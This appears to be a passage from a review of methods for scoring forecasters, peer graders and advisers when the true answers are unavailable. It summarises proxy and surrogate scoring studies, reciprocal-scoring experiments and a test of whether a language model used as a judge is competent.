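Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Data Reliability Scoring*, make a similar distinction for data that nobody can check directly, such as the diagnoses a hospital reports to an insurer. Most theory requires only that the truth get the highest score. Chen, Feng and colleagues also want better reports to score higher than worse ones, but they prove that this is sometimes impossible. If the insurer has only a related measurement, such as a cheap blood test, and doesn't know how the test results relate to the disease, no score can always rank reports by their number of errors.

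Their own score shows why this matters for rare events. For yes-or-no data, it ranks reports in large samples by

(successes reported correctly × failures reported correctly) − (successes misreported × failures misreported).

Suppose 10 of 100 migrations fail. One report misses five of the failures and makes no other mistakes, so it scores 90 × 5, or 450, out of a possible 900. Another catches all ten failures but wrongly flags nine sound migrations, so it scores 81 × 10, or 810. The second report scores higher, even though it makes nine errors and the first makes five. A firm that especially wants to avoid failures would probably agree with this ranking, but one that only counted errors would not.

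### Tournaments scored twice

Liu, Wang and Chen (*Surrogate Scoring Rules*, 2020) tested error-corrected scores on 14 sets of human judgments. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and three from a later competition run by a US intelligence research agency. In the other seven, students and laboratory colleagues answered questions on topics such as state capitals and artwork prices. The substitute label came from a randomly chosen peer's forecast. The researchers compared each person's average substitute score with their average score from the real answers.

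Under the Brier score, the correlation between scores from substitute labels and scores from real outcomes was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 datasets. Scoring people against the crowd's average, pushed toward 0 or 1, reached that level in at most six. Of three other peer-prediction methods, one reached it in at most two datasets and the others in none. Their inventors designed these three to reward honesty, not to reproduce Brier scores.

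The corrected penalties were on average about four-fifths the size of the true ones. This doesn't change the order of the forecasters, but a firm that paid them by an absolute standard would overpay them, especially the worst ones.

A correlation of 0.8 also allows many mistakes about who ranks highest. If both scores followed a bell curve, only 56 per cent of the people in the top tenth by one score would be in the top tenth by the other. In a later analysis of the same kinds of data, the three researchers found that about 40 per cent of the people in the top tenth by the substitute score were also in the top tenth by Brier score.

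Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, asked how often a substitute can pick the better of two forecasters. They used one year of Good Judgment data and took the crowd's average forecast, a, as the basis for their proxy:

a²/(a² + (1 − a)²).

This turns an average of 0.7 into 0.84. The study covered 210 pairs of people who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, it used either the proxy or the real outcomes on up to 30 questions to pick a winner, then checked that choice against the outcomes of 30 other questions.

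With 30 questions, the forecaster who scored better against the proxy also scored better in the check 65 per cent of the time. But the check was unreliable too, since the same forecaster scored better on two sets of 30 real outcomes only 71 per cent of the time. If each set identifies the better forecaster with probability c and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which equals 0.71 when c is about 0.82. By the same reasoning, the proxy identified the better forecaster about 73 per cent of the time. Using the crowd's opinion instead of outcomes therefore raised the error rate from about 18 to 27 per cent.

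With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes. Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, and two people forecast 0.7 and 0.9. Scored against the outcome, the person who said 0.9 gets the better Brier score 70 per cent of the time. If the crowd's average is 0.6, the proxy is 0.69, and the person who said 0.7 always scores better against it. A firm that has seen only a few outcomes may therefore learn more about its advisers by scoring them against a good crowd's forecasts, provided the advisers had no reason to tailor their own forecasts to the crowd's.

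The people in these datasets had no such reason, because the researchers calculated the substitute scores afterwards. Witkowski and colleagues leave experiments on incentives to future work, and note that paying forecasters by a proxy made from their own forecasts would bring back the uninformative equilibria of peer prediction.

### Students who grade one another

*Simulation-Based Approaches for Evaluating Information Elicitation Mechanisms and Information Aggregation Algorithms* (Burrell, 2023) examines about 10,900 grades that students gave one another over four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. Burrell ranked the graders by the squared distance between their grades and the grades the course finally awarded, then tested how well twelve ways of scoring graders against one another reproduced that ranking.

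One of the simplest methods, which penalizes graders for their squared distance from the average peer grade, did about as well as any. Most peer-prediction methods did worse, though two improved considerably when Burrell added a statistical model of the graders' reliability and bias. The comparison may overstate how well the simple method works, because an algorithm set some of the awarded grades by combining instructors' grades with the students' own. Agreeing with other students therefore counted partly as being accurate. But the simple method also ranked graders well in simulations, where Burrell knew the true grades.

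Rewards for students need to be more than right on average because, as Burrell points out, an 80 per cent chance of an A and a 20 per cent chance of an F is not the same as a certain B. Burrell also measured how far a student could climb the ranking by grading dishonestly. The methods that ranked honest graders best tended to be easier to game, which suggests a trade-off. Correcting for each grader's leniency or harshness made one family of methods much harder to game but worse at ranking.

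Burrell used simulations based on computer science courses at the University of British Columbia to test whether peer grades could replace an instructor's. Several peers were unlikely to be clearly better than one instructor at estimating the true grade. Collecting more grades helped most. With 480 peer grades and 60 instructor grades to divide among 120 pieces of work, estimates were most accurate on average when instructors graded work that peers had also graded. The worst errors were smaller when instructors graded some of the work alone and the peer grades were spread over the rest.

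### An experiment that changed what people were paid for

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) varied the rule for awarding prizes. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people online to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Everyone received $5 and was randomly assigned to one of three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In the first group, the prizes went to the people whose predictions were closest to the real outcomes. In the second, they went to those whose predictions were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in an earlier tournament. In the third, the researchers chose the winners at random. Seventeen superforecasters also competed for prizes based on real outcomes.

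The table gives errors relative to the average of the lottery group, in standard deviations, so a lower number is better.

| What decided the prizes | People | Median error | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Closeness to real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Closeness to real outcomes (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

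Paying people to match the superforecasters worked about as well as paying them for accuracy, and both worked better than a lottery. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought likely, the group paid on outcomes did slightly but significantly better (−0.61 versus −0.51). That measure is hard to interpret because it penalizes an honest range. If the temperature turns out to be 75 degrees, someone who gave 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 as the five points of their range gets a penalty of 1,125, while someone who gave 80 for all five gets 125.

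This experiment is direct evidence that a substitute label can motivate people, but the conditions were favorable. The superforecasters on the panel were apparently also competing on real outcomes, so they had a reason to be accurate that didn't depend on anyone else's opinion. The participants couldn't influence the panel, and nobody stood to gain from a particular forecast. The prizes averaged only about $1.20 per person. Two consultants paid to match each other would have no panel to keep them accurate, and one of them might have a personal interest in the answer.

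### When good forecasters agree

In their second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. The teams predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under current conditions and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each person's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median. The basic death forecasts could be checked against actual deaths, but nobody could observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt.

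The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. But the forecasts of deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, while the official count was nearly 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The official 2020 count was at least within the range the forecasters thought plausible, and people paid on real outcomes might have been just as far off. Even so, two teams that read the same epidemiological models could agree closely with each other even if those models were wrong.

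In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, by 15 per cent on average. This is what we would expect from people who care about both the truth and the bonus. Suppose a forecaster believes that t people will die and expects the other team's median to be g. If α is the weight they put on being right and π is the weight they put on the bonus, their best report is

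(αt + πg)/(α + π).

With equal weights, someone who believes the figure is 350,000 but expects the other team to say 280,000 would report 315,000. This does no harm in the model that Karger and colleagues use, because forecasters in it have no reason to expect the others' average to differ from their own estimate. But an expert who knows something the others don't does have reason to expect a difference.

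Their example is a forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know. If the other team is unlikely to have seen it, the forecaster scores better by ignoring it. They recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5 per cent. But in a team of 12, as in the COVID-19 study, it is 28 per cent. If each person has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the article, even a team of 50 will miss it 61 per cent of the time. Whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

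Despite this problem, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes using reciprocal scoring for long-range questions about threats to humanity, which are hard to score in the usual way. The method would give forecasters a reason to think hard about such questions, but few later outcomes would reveal a mistake they all shared.

### Where the crowd misleads

Crowd-based scores do worst when a few experts disagree with everyone else. Suppose people give the probability that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg), and their average answer is 0.7. The proxy used by Witkowski and colleagues would then be 0.84. Someone who knows the answer and says 0.05 gets a penalty of about 0.63, while someone who says 0.9 gets only 0.003. Scored against the truth, the penalties would be 0.0025 and 0.81. One such reversal may not matter much if the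 expert and the crowd are both right about most other questions, but firms often hire experts for the questions the crowd gets wrong.

The proxy can also be too extreme when forecasters rely on the same evidence. Witkowski and colleagues imagine a coin that is equally likely to land heads 80 per cent of the time or 20 per cent. Two people each flip it once in private, see heads, and forecast a 0.68 chance of heads on the next flip. Together, their two flips justify a forecast of about 0.76, so pushing the average upward makes sense. If they had both seen the same flip, 0.68 would still be right, but the formula would turn it into 0.82.

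The formula can rank advisers in the wrong order for rare events, even if the crowd's average forecast is exactly right. Suppose a plan has a 0.1 chance of disaster and the average forecast is also 0.1. The formula turns that average into a proxy of 0.012, so an adviser who reports 0.01 scores better than one who correctly reports 0.1. With real outcomes, the correct adviser would score better on average, but the firm might have to wait through many plans without a disaster before the difference showed.

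Substitute labels are less reliable in small groups. Witkowski and colleagues included each person's own forecast in the crowd average used to score them. This makes little difference with hundreds of forecasters, but in a group of four, each adviser's own forecast would make up a quarter of the average. Leaving out the scored adviser fixes this, but the average of the remaining three is noisier. Error-corrected scores also need enough data to estimate the error rates. When the three researchers who proposed surrogate scores later cut their datasets to four or five forecasts per question, the correlations with true scores fell for every method. Surrogate scores still had correlations above 0.5 in at least half of the datasets, but the simpler proxy reached 0.8 more often.

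### Checking a language model that acts as judge

If a firm wants to use a language model to score its advisers, it first needs to know whether the model is competent. De Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes a way to test this without knowing the correct answers. The firm gives the model a list of criteria and an item to label. The model labels the item and supplies a second item as its equivalent. A checker then chooses at random whether to compare how parts of the two items meet each criterion or to compare the items' overall results. The model has to pass several rounds.

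De Wynter tried this with three rounds per item on artificial strings of zeros and ones whose correct labels were known. OpenAI's o3-mini passed on 81 per cent of items that followed rules it had been shown and 28 per cent of those that followed unfamiliar rules. For a decision tree, a much simpler program, the figures were 100 and 5 per cent. The pass rate therefore indicated which rules each judge knew. De Wynter proved that a judge that doesn't know an item's label has at most a 1 in 64 chance of passing all three rounds, so o3-mini either knew the labels of some unfamiliar items or didn't fit the proof's assumptions.

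The checker has to apply the criteria itself, and the guarantee is only as reliable as those criteria. A judge could pass every round using the consultants' faulty checklist and still approve plan A. A judge that labels well may also rank other models unfairly. The judges that Kim, Garg and colleagues studied underrated models more accurate than themselves, which are the models a firm would most want to find.

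Ranking models by their agreement with one another can also put the wrong one first. In the test on Colombian law, the best model answered more accurately than the majority, so it must have disagreed with the majority on at least 6.2 per cent of the questions. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have had a perfect agreement score and ranked above the best model, despite being less accurate.
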